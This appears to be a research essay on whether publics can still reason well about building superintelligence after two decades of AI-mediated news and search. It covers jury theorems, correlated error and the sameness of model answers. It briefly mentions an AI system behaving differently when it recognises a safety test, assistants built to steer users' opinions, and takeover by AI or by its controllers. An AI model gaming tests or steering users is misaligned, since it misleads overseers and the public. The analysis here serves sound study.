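# Whether societies can still deliberate well about superintelligence after two decades of AI-mediated information

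## Twenty years of AI-mediated information: the scenario and the question

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including physics, military planning and drafting laws. No such system exists yet. Whether anyone should build one, and on what conditions, is a political question as well as a technical one, and people will answer it based on what they know and believe at the time. AI that falls well short of superintelligence is already changing how people come to know and believe things.

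Most of that change comes from language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are language models that people can talk to. AI-mediated information is information that an AI system has selected, summarised, written or explained before it reaches a person. Examples include a chatbot's answer about what a new tax bill contains, the summary that a search engine shows above its links, and social media feeds, where software selects and ranks posts but does not write them.

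Suppose AI-mediated information becomes the norm within a few years, but superintelligence doesn't arrive until the 2040s. By then, news, search, advice and persuasion would have passed through AI for about twenty years. Could people and institutions still reason well about whether to build superintelligence, on what terms, and how much authority to give it?

### A late arrival

Trends measured in late 2026 point to a faster path than this one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports quick gains in the abilities that speed up AI research. The late scenario therefore needs something to slow development.

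Physical limits could also delay superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the largest training runs (the computations that produce a new model) can grow roughly 10,000-fold before power supply and other constraints limit further growth, probably well within a decade. Even with enough power, developers could run short of chips or data, or be held back by delays inside the hardware. Better algorithms might add another 1,000-fold, if they keep their past ratio to growth in computing. Together these gains would amount to a ten-million-fold increase over ten years, or about fivefold a year, compared with a recent rate of tenfold or more. The essay treats this as ample for AI far beyond human ability, and gives such AI a serious chance of arriving within the decade. But if a ten-million-fold increase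 is not enough, developers will have used up the easy growth by the mid-2030s and further growth will be slow.

AI that does its own research might find a way round such limits, though how far it could do so is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was doing part of the work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more inclined to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Experiments need chips however many AI researchers there are, so a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. If Davidson is right about that, a world could have AI capable of nearly all research work and still wait years for superintelligence,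 which is close to what this scenario assumes.

A halt by agreement would produce the delay more directly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the METR findings as a sign that AI may take over its own improvement (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) in less than a year. Among the ways this could be avoided, Mowshowitz includes outsiders stopping the laboratories and the laboratories choosing to stop. To fit the scenario, such a halt would have to last some fifteen years or more. It would also change the question somewhat, because society would already have decided once to stop. In the 2040s it would be deciding whether to lift the halt, and many voters would have taken no part in imposing it.

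Slow diffusion could also leave developers without enough revenue for ever larger training runs, because firms, hospitals and ministries take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. Even if that disappointed investors, AI could still supply what most people read, because information is among the easiest uses to spread. A search company can put an AI summary in front of all its users in a week, while a hospital may need ten years to change how it keeps its records.

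Whatever the cause, the delay changes who decides. On the fast path, nearly everyone who takes part in the decision finished school before chatbots existed. But anyone under forty in 2045 was seventeen or younger when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### How far the shift has gone

The best figures on AI-mediated information are about news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, runs a yearly online survey, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The survey's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

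The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. Use stayed at 6% in the United States, according to Press Gazette's account of the same survey, and was 4% in Britain and 14% in South Korea. People who follow the news most intensively are also more likely to use chatbots for it (18%) than those who look at the news once a day (7%). Findings about today's users may therefore not apply to the less interested people who would make up most of the public in 2045.

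Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The average across everyone is 20%, well below the 37% who say they trust most news most of the time. The Reuters Institute takes the gap between users and non-users as a sign that much of the distrust comes from people who have never tried the technology. That may be so, but the figures cannot show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or whether people use them only if they already trust them. The institute leans towards the second explanation for now, because asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate act. It would become less deliberate if AI answers appeared wherever people already look for news.

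Across the 27 markets where the institute asked the question, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of the whole sample, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share works out at a little over 40%, and Press Gazette reports it as 42%. The Decoder, a news site about AI, ran the 4% figure under a heading to the effect that almost nobody clicks through, although its text added that the gap partly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. People tend to flatter themselves when they report their own habits, but two in five users saying they regularly go to the source is still very different from one in twenty-five.

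Asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news, at 42% of users. About a third ask for the latest news, about a third ask for a summary, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. This last use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. For people who use chatbots this way, the chatbot does part of the work of judging sources, which readers used to do themselves or leave to a newspaper's reputation.

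All of this concerns only chatbots that people open on purpose for news, and general use is far larger. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole, with no separate figure for ChatGPT, its main consumer product. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The two totals can't be added together because they cover different periods and many of the same people.

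Search may matter more than either. The Decoder reported that AI Mode, the version of Google Search in which a language model answers the query, had more than a billion monthly users by the middle of 2026. Google's ordinary results include AI Overviews, short generated summaries above the links, in every market of the Reuters survey except France. Google's chief executive described the two as merging into one experience (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). For now, Google shows links to reporting instead of summaries for many queries about breaking news, but it does provide summaries for background questions about a story. A person can therefore read a lot of AI-written explanation in a week and truthfully say in a survey that they never use a chatbot for news.

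On the widest reading of "AI-mediated", a future in which most information passes through AI is partly here. Social media and video networks, whose software chooses what each person sees, have overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used route to news. If the term covers only what a language model wrote or explained, that future is still a long way off, at least for news. Weekly use of AI for news would have to grow fivefold to reach half the public. At three percentage points a year, that would take until about 2039. At last year's rate of proportional growth, it would take four or five years. Two surveys are far too few to choose between these projections, and the flat American figure is a reason to doubt both. Even weekly use by half the public would leave AI well short of being most people's main source. But both dates fall before the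 middle of the 2040s, so the scenario requires no break with present trends in how people get their information. Its doubtful assumption is that superintelligence will arrive so late.

### What a society would have to decide

The first decision is whether to build superintelligence now, later, or never. A decision to wait is hard to maintain because it holds only as long as every actor capable of building superintelligence either agrees to it or can be stopped.

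If the answer is yes, someone has to control it, whether a company, a government, a group of allied states or some international body. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from the better-known one of the AI itself escaping control. A public could solve the engineering problem of keeping the AI under control and still give a few people power that nobody could take back.

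Someone must also decide what proof of safety is enough, including what sort of evidence counts, who gets to inspect it, and how much remaining risk is tolerable when everyone bears it. Few voters or legislators could assess such evidence unaided. In the 2040s many of them would presumably ask an AI system to explain it, and that system would be commenting on its own successors.

The last issue is how much authority a superintelligent system should have. It might only give advice, or it might run power grids, set budgets, decide court cases or command weapons, and people who build AI already disagree about how far this should go. It matters a lot whether that authority can be withdrawn later. Approving an arrangement that nobody can undo requires better judgment than approving one that a parliament can reverse after five bad years.

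These choices are connected, and societies may have little time to make them even after a long wait. Forethought's essay illustrates this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer an ultimatum. The real crisis lasted days, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The essay argues that once AI can replace human researchers, technology could advance at roughly ten times its former speed while people still think, argue and vote at their usual pace. Some decisions would also have to be made before any trustworthy superintelligence exists to help with them. A society in the 2040s might therefore have only a few months to choose after two decades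 of preparation time, and would have to rely on whatever habits of reasoning it had kept or developed by then.

### Two opposed arguments

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* sorts the possible effects of AI on how people work out what is true into improvements, unintended damage, and damage that people cause on purpose. The pessimistic argument about the 2040s draws on both kinds of damage.

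1. Most people come to rely on a handful of language models that give similar answers to similar questions. The variety of claims and ways of reasoning in circulation falls. People's errors, which used to differ and partly cancel out (as the jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes, requires), become the same errors.
2. With a good answer always at hand, fewer people do the reading, reporting and research that renew what a society knows in common. The shared stock of knowledge thins.
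3. After years of relying on AI, people lose the ability to check what it tells them, including what it tells them about AI.
4. Companies, governments or AI systems with a stake in the outcome use the same channels to steer opinion.
5. Therefore the public and the institutions of the 2040s decide about superintelligence badly, and worse than they would have done without those twenty years.

The third premise is especially important. People can repair narrow or thin information as long as they can notice the problem. But *Project ideas*, Finnveden's list of research proposals, raises the possibility that a bad enough information landscape would not correct itself, because people might no longer have the judgement to switch to something better. If so, the other losses could become permanent instead of lasting perhaps a decade.

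Optimists start from the same technology.

1. AI makes it cheaper to find things out. A question that once took a day in a library takes a minute, in the reader's own language and at a level the reader can follow.
2. AI makes it cheaper to test what one has found, by tracing a claim to its source, redoing a calculation or producing the best case for the other side.
3. When finding and testing become cheap, people and institutions do more of both, also on contested public questions.
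4. Twenty years give them time to learn which systems mislead, and to repair or abandon those.
5. Therefore later publics decide about superintelligence better than the public of 2026 could.

The third premise is about people's behaviour, and technology alone cannot make it true. Easy ways to check information improve a decision only if people use them when the answer might be unwelcome.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite much of the same evidence. A third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable. An optimist sees people checking what they read, perhaps more often than newspaper readers ever did, while a pessimist sees them handing over the task they most needed to keep. Among people who click through to a source, chatbot users are more likely than search or social media users to be verifying something. That may reflect a general healthy suspicion of chatbots,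 or only the habits of the unusually keen people who adopted them first.

The delay could also help or harm deliberation. Finnveden thinks it is unclear whether AI will become good at analysing such questions before or after it acquires the capabilities that make them urgent. If superintelligence arrives in the 2040s, good analysis is more likely to come first, because there would be years with capable AI advisers but no superintelligence. But if the pessimists are right, people would be losing the ability to judge the advice during those same years.

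## What collective epistemic capacity is, and what this decision demands of it

Collective epistemic capacity is a society's ability to find out what is true, weigh reasons, notice its errors and act on what it concludes. It is a property of the whole system of people, newspapers, courts, laboratories, elections and software, so researchers cannot measure it by testing citizens one at a time.

The capacity starts with varied inputs. People who bring different evidence, experience and methods to a question notice different things, whereas ten reporters working from one press release provide little more information than one would. People also need independent judgement, which they lose when they copy each other or a common source. A society then needs ways to pool what people think, such as votes, juries, scientific review and deliberation. Deliberation means reaching a collective judgement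 by exchanging and weighing reasons, not only by counting votes. Finally, a society needs ways to find and correct error. These include audits, repeated experiments, opposition parties and appeal courts, as well as epistemic vigilance, the habits by which ordinary people judge how competent and honest a source is.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) traces the case for diversity and vigilance to several decades of social epistemology, the study of how knowledge depends on other people. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes understanding why a claim is true from relying on a source that is usually right. Most people rely on sources for most things, and no society could work otherwise. But someone has to understand the reasons, or nobody will notice when a usually reliable source is wrong.

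Surveys often measure something easier than collective capacity, such as what individuals know. But a crowd can know something that few of its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) recounts how the scientist Francis Galton collected the guesses from a weight-judging competition at a cattle fair in 1906. The median guess fell within 0.8% of the ox's actual weight and easily beat the individual guesses.

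Trust in institutions can also mislead. Before 2008 investors trusted the credit rating agencies, which had given top ratings to bundles of American mortgages that lost much of their value when house prices fell. Low polarisation can mislead too. China showed little open political division when the Great Leap Forward began in 1958, but local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state kept collecting grain from starving villages.

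Consensus is the easiest of these to mistake for good judgement, because unanimity looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. A group can also judge well without consensus. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if a person puts one question to twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers end up on each side in about 61% of cases.

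### The Condorcet jury theorem and correlated error

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for the wisdom of crowds in 1785. He considered a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether another is mistaken. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows, just as thousands of tosses will almost certainly reveal a coin's slight bias when a few might not.

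If voters do worse than chance, the same mathematics makes a large majority almost certainly wrong. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that a 60 to 40 vote implies an average voter accuracy of either 60% or 40%, and that we cannot tell which from the vote count.

Suppose 101 people have to judge whether a safety test is sound, and each is independently right 60% of the time. On average about 61 of them get it right, with a standard deviation of about five. A majority takes 51 votes, roughly two standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

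Now suppose 60 of them adopt the answer of one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Average individual accuracy rises to about 72%, because (60 × 0.8 + 41 × 0.6) / 101 ≈ 0.72. But 60 votes are a majority, so the group is now right exactly when the adviser is, and its error rate rises from about 2% to 20%. The group benefits only if the adviser is right more than about 98% of the time, which was the group's accuracy without the adviser.

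Each of the 60 acted reasonably and became a better judge by following the adviser. The harm comes from correlated error, which occurs when many people are wrong in the same way because they rely on the same source. If each of the 60 had a separate, independent adviser who was also right 80% of the time, average accuracy would still be 72%, but the majority would almost never be wrong.

The adviser does not need 60 followers to do damage:

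| People who follow the adviser | Average individual accuracy | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 17 | 63% | 90% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 60 | 72% | 80% |

*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives the tipping point in general form. It uses a standard model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes on private judgement. Δp is the margin by which voters using private judgement favour the correct option over its rival. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as long as π is below Δp / (1 + Δp). Voters who are right 60% of the time have a margin of 0.2, which puts the limit at one in six. Above that limit, a mistaken leader carries the majority however many people vote.

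*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that when the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes equals π squared, where π is the chance that a voter follows the leader. If one voter in six follows the leader, the correlation is less than 0.03, which would be easy to miss. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand people vary as much as those of about ten independent people. If the shared influence only adds noise, a larger crowd still finds the truth, but more slowly. The harm is lasting if the influence sometimes pushes the typical voter's accuracy below 50%, because extra votes don't help in those cases.

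### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the question has a correct answer, that followers copy the adviser completely, that the adviser gives everyone the same answer, and that nobody discusses anything before voting. It also assumes that the 101 people were fully independent to begin with. Real voters read the same reports and share a language and concepts, so they make some of the same errors even when they never speak to each other.

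Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crowd's maximum accuracy is roughly the chance that the evidence everyone shares points the right way. If that evidence misleads people one time in ten, even a huge electorate is right only about 90% of the time. An adviser who is right 95% of the time would improve that electorate's decisions but worsen those of the idealised group of 101.

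Deference is not always harmful either. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that following opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make voters more accurate without destroying their independence. But *Are good leaders truly good*, a paper from the University of Tokyo, shows that the jury theorem can fail precisely because a leader is reliable, since people have more reason to follow a reliable leader than a bad one.

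How much people copy makes a large difference in practice. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, asked 336 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge from chest scans whether lung nodules were malignant. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 test scans (83%), so it closely matches the adviser in the example. The researchers then grouped the novices' answers into hypothetical committees of three and compared the results with what independent errors would have produced.

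Novices without AI were right 68% of the time. Their committees were right 71% of the time, about five percentage points short of the independent benchmark. Access to the AI during the test raised individual accuracy to about 76% and committee accuracy to 83%, and cut the shortfall to about two points. Committees of novices who had the AI in both training and the test were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI itself. The shortfall widened only for novices who had seen the AI's annotations in training but worked without it afterwards. They became more accurate individually, but their committees fell more than six points short of the benchmark.

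So a shared adviser can make a group's errors less alike, although it makes the errors of the 101 voters more alike. The novices disagreed with the AI about two thirds of the time when it was wrong, and less than a quarter of the time when it was right. They could do this because they were looking at the scans themselves. Few voters will have comparable evidence to look at when an AI system explains why a superintelligent one would be safe.

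### What diversity can and cannot do

Jury theorems treat diversity as independence between people's errors, but diversity may also help a group search for solutions. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem under which a group of varied problem-solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while someone in a mixed group can usually improve on the solution where the others stopped. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later objected that the theorem has little content once its assumptions are granted. Those assumptions are demanding, since everyone must be reasonably able and must recognise a better solution when someone proposes it. Engineers can test models of two bridge designs to see which one holds, but people comparing two plans for controlling superintelligence may not be able to tell which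 is better.

Diversity also helps a group less when one member is far more capable than the others. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested groups of language models. Deliberation among three copies of one model was no more accurate than pooling that model's separate estimates. Mixed groups did better in some comparisons, but the paper concludes that when members share biases, a crowd cannot beat a consistently superior member. If AI advisers become much better than people at judging technical evidence, the case for pooling human judgement will depend less on its overall accuracy and more on whether it catches the advisers' rare but serious mistakes.

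Deliberation gives each person a wider range of evidence, but it also reduces the differences between people because they end up knowing the same things. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three failures of plain voting that discussion can repair. Voting counts widely known evidence many times, gives people with a lot of evidence no more weight than people with almost none, and misses facts that matter only in combination when different people hold them. In their model, deliberation usually improves majority decisions, though they also find four kinds of case in which it makes those decisions worse. AI may cause a loss of variety, which would leave people with less to tell each other.

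### Why superintelligence is a hard case

A society can't practise on superintelligence. Crowds judge best when their members can keep producing new, independent evidence, as when several laboratories each run their own test for a virus. Political decisions usually rest on a limited set of shared facts, and there is especially little evidence for a decision about superintelligence. Tests on weaker systems help, but people would also have to judge whether the results apply to a far more capable system.

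Experts disagree, and nobody has a track record on this question that would show whom to believe. In theory, the best voting rule for a two-way choice gives more weight to more competent voters. Weather forecasters earn that weight by being right about rain hundreds of times, but no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive has yet been proved right. Still, disagreement alone is no reason to dismiss the experts. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. When the advisers split 8 to 6, the majority is still right about 85% of the time. Advisers trained in the same few laboratories would be less independent, so their majority would deserve less confidence.

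Some mistakes may be permanent. The jury theorem treats all errors alike, but building an unsafe system could be far worse than needlessly delaying a safe one. If it were 99 times as bad, building would make sense only for a society at least 99% confident that the system was safe. A group that is right 80% of the time falls short of that standard, and so do the 101 independent voters, whose majority is right 98% of the time. Delay also does irreversible harm, including deaths from diseases that better technology might have cured, so the ratio is open to dispute. Whatever the ratio, society has to catch errors before it acts, while most institutions learn mainly from errors they have already made.

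Interested parties also hold much of the technical evidence. The company that trains a system has the training records and internal test results, and it stands to gain from a favourable verdict. If it publishes a selective account, the analysts who rely on that account will all miss the same facts, however careful or numerous they are. Outside inspectors with access to the original records would improve the group's accuracy more than a much larger vote would.

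Parts of the question may have no correct answer. Whether a given method will keep a system under control is a matter of fact, even if nobody can yet establish it. How much risk people should accept in exchange for cheaper medicine also depends on their values. Philosophers disagree about whether value questions have correct answers, and the jury theorem applies only to questions that do. Where there is no correct answer, good collective reasoning means that people understand the trade-off they are making and that those who bear the risk have a say.

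### How well publics reasoned before AI

Even before AI, the public never resembled 101 independent voters, and political scientists have long disagreed about how well it reasoned. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed sides between interviews that their answers looked almost random.

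Random answers tend to cancel out in a large electorate. If nine voters in ten toss a coin and the tenth knows the answer, the majority will nearly always be right. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found something like this in *The Rational Public* (1992), a study of fifty years of American polls. Public opinion as a whole was mostly stable, and when it changed, it was usually in understandable response to events.

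Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) challenges this defence at its weakest point. Caplan compared the public's economic beliefs with those of economists and found that people erred in consistent directions, for instance by underrating the benefits of foreign trade, so their errors do not cancel out. Economists may not always be the right standard, but this is the right kind of objection, because correlated errors break the jury theorem.

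The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives the fullest defence of the public in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that including many people brings in varied ways of thinking, deliberation weeds out poor options, and majority voting then combines people's judgments of the options that remain. Rule by the many should therefore do at least as well as rule by a few clever people, even if most citizens know little. Elizabeth Anderson and David Estlund also value democracy for the quality of its decisions, but are less convinced by the mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson finds Condorcet's assumptions implausible and Estlund considers his theorem too shaky a foundation, though many such objections lose force against newer versions of the theorem.

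In much of this dispute, the two sides are addressing different questions. Converse and Caplan measured what individuals believe, while Landemore defends institutions that combine those beliefs. Both sides could be right, since individual voters may know little while the public still decides tolerably well. Neither side offers evidence that voters once assessed unfamiliar technical risks on their own. Voters took their cues from parties, newspapers, churches, unions and better-informed friends.

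That makes cue-taking the fair baseline for the 2040s, and it need not be a bad one. If the 60 followers in the example divided equally among three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. With six such advisers it would be right about 98% of the time, as often as if nobody had followed anyone. Newspapers that printed the same agency report were never fully independent, so the real figure before AI was surely lower. An AI-mediated public would judge less accurately than before mainly if it took its cues from fewer separate sources, or from sources with more similar errors. More accurate advisers could offset some of that loss.

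### Whose capacity counts

Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on improving everyone's reasoning or on helping the clearest thinkers reason even better. The answer probably varies with the decision. A few company executives and heads of government could decide whether to start building superintelligence. Only specialists could examine the technical evidence for safety. Legislators, courts and voters would have more influence over how much authority a system receives, at least in democracies.

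Leaving everything to the most competent has some mathematical support, because adding less able members to a group can make its majority less reliable if the loss in average accuracy outweighs the benefit of numbers. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others. But he argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded under epistocracy, or rule by a competent few, could rightly object. This objection is especially strong for decisions about superintelligence, because there is no record of past success to select by and many of the people who best understand the evidence work for companies with a stake in the answer.

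Small groups are also no safer from correlated error. If five members of a nine-person national security council follow the same adviser, that adviser controls the council, and officials in one government may well use the same AI system. Forethought also raises the possibility that an elite could keep good information for itself and deliberately leave everyone else with a distorted picture. The elite would then have excellent judgement and use it to serve its own ends.

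The public's task is more limited than the experts', but experts cannot do it for them. Voters need to notice when officials or experts are hiding something, serving themselves or contradicting one another, and they need some way to replace them. This doesn't require understanding how a safety test works. Low scores on political quizzes are weak evidence that voters can't do it, because it depends more on vigilance, on independent sources that would report the problem, and on institutions that still have the power to respond. A permanent grant of authority would remove that power, so the public's judgement matters most before anyone makes such a grant.

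## Homogenization: loss of variety in what people read and think

The pessimistic argument about the 2040s starts from homogenization, a fall in the variety of claims, framings or reasoning that people encounter or produce. Researchers use the word for several different changes, and not all of them would harm a decision about superintelligence.

Suppose a company reports that its new system obeyed every order to shut down during a test, and a thousand people ask chatbots what this means. The answers may share their wording, which does little harm if the content still varies. They may make the same claims, for example by all citing the same five facts and leaving out that the company designed the test itself. Or they may share their reasoning. If every answer compares the test to a crash test for cars, readers may not consider that an AI system, unlike a car, might recognise a test and behave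 differently in it. But the answers may also agree because the test is sound and the evidence shows it, and then the lack of variety is no loss.

Even correct answers can narrow what people know when a question has several good ones. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* makes this point about explanations and methods as well as facts, and reports that leading models often give the same few standard answers when many are valid. If students all learn the same explanation of inflation, none of them will know how to explain a case it doesn't cover.

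### Where the sameness comes from

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so they learn common phrases and ideas better than rare ones. Developers then train them to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers have often blamed this later training for making their answers so similar.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers become similar before the training stages that reward preferred or correct answers. They put 100 open-ended questions to several openly available models at successive stages of training and collected 50 answers to each question. After the first of these stages, in which a model only learns to follow instructions, most sets of answers already had an average similarity above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. The later reward stages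 added only a little.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to change a model's metaphors by training it on about a thousand sample answers, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still called time a river in 48% of its attempts, and it did not take up the sandwich comparison until they repeated it five to seven times. A single sample that used the model's most common image for a topic had a much stronger effect, raising that image's share to between 48% and 92% of attempts. The researchers conclude that later training brings out tendencies the model picked up from its original text but rarely creates new ones. Metaphors are a narrow test, and the model was small. But if the finding holds more widely, developers cannot restore variety just by adding more varied samples at the end of training.

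Reasoning may also become more alike because developers reward models for correct and helpful answers and rarely check whether a model can reach an answer by different routes. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that the success of step-by-step reasoning has made this worse. It cites an experiment in which a model had to learn labels for vehicles. Most of the labels followed a simple rule, but a few broke it. Reasoning step by step made the model four times slower to learn the right labels, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.

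This matters mainly because a few systems now write for hundreds of millions of people, and their developers build them from similar data by similar methods. A popular model's quirks turn up in schoolwork, official letters and many newspapers, so they reach more people than the quirks of any one newspaper.

### How varied are the claims?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured claims rather than wording. They took 200 prompt templates from real ChatGPT conversations, all requests for information or informative writing, and inserted each of 155 topics into every template. Thirty topics were general. The other 125, which the researchers picked by hand, included historical events and public figures from 12 countries, such as the Soweto uprising and Diego Maradona.

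They put these prompts to 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI GPT families, released between 2023 and 2025. Each model answered once from its training alone and once with retrieval, in which the researchers supplied relevant passages from 20 web pages. This produced 1.7 million answers, which another language model split into about 70 million individual claims, roughly 40 per answer.

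Software then grouped claims that meant the same thing, counting two claims as the same only if each implied the other. Ordinary measures of similarity are too crude for this. For example, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not get a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1.

To measure variety, Wright and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species:

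D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, D is about 1.2, even though the model still makes four different claims. D is called the effective number of claims, and doubling it means twice the variety.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on the top pages from a Google search for each topic's name. Small samples make a varied source look less varied than it is, so they trimmed the models' samples to the same level of completeness as the search samples. They could not fully correct the search samples, whose true variety is probably higher than measured.

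| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical model, no retrieval | about 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | about 1,600 |
| Top 20 search pages | about 2,330 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 search pages | about 3,110 |

GPT-5 scored about 16% lower for variety than the 40 pages. Wright and colleagues give the gap as 18.6% because they measure it as a share of GPT-5's score. A typical model without retrieval offered less than a third as much variety as those pages. The margins of error for search are wide, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the overall ranking.

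Larger models did worse on variety. Small models scored about 220 points above medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 points below. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so tend to produce the most likely claims. This is a problem for the optimists, because people who want the most capable adviser will usually choose a large model.

Retrieval increased variety most for general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the web pages were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across countries), though the researchers ran their searches from the United States. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on how varied the web remains, and it will shrink if AI-written pages fill the web.

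The models also leaned towards English-language knowledge. When Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles, the claims overlapped significantly more with the English article than with the local-language one for five of eight countries. The difference was not significant for the other three, and no country showed more overlap with the local-language article. A well-sourced account of an event may therefore never reach people who rely on a model if it exists mainly in Korean or Portuguese.

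Variety has risen since 2023 in three of the four model families, with sharp increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qwen hardly moved, and the largest Llama models became less varied. Different models also made quite different claims, so asking two or three of them should widen what a person sees. Sameness can therefore fall, and twenty years would leave plenty of time for it to fall further.

The comparison with search has two weaknesses. The score doesn't measure whether a claim is true or relevant, so a page full of invented history would raise it. And hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic, so a person may well learn more from one AI answer with 40 claims than from the single page they would otherwise have opened. But the public as a whole draws on a smaller pool of claims, because the next person's answer contains many of the same ones.

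### From texts to people

Less variety in what people read does not necessarily make their thinking less varied. Sourati and colleagues review research on language, perspective and reasoning, but much of their evidence concerns models. In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values and morals 1,000 times. Its answers varied far less than people's and were closest to those from rich Western societies. This is evidence about the model, and readers may still disagree with what it writes.

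In one of the reviewed experiments, participants who had ChatGPT's help with a creative task produced more ideas and more detailed ones, and the least experienced writers gained most, but different participants' ideas were more alike. In another, people wrote about social media with an assistant built to favour one side. Their texts tended to favour that side, as did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards. Other work compared texts before and after a model had polished them. The polished versions were more alike in complexity, and it was harder to guess the writer's politics, age or personality from them.

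Polishing affects wording and can even protect people, since readers who would discriminate against a dialect have fewer clues to it. The creative task shows that helping each individual can reduce variety across the group, the pattern that matters most for collective judgement. The experiment with the biased assistant shows that opinions can move, but it tested deliberate steering more than ordinary use. All of this work is short-term. Sourati and colleagues list the lasting effects of reliance on models among the open questions and say that long-term studies are lacking.

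They also cite Hong and Page's theorem about varied problem-solvers as evidence that losing variety is harmful. The theorem rests on demanding assumptions, so it gives a reason to worry but doesn't measure the harm.

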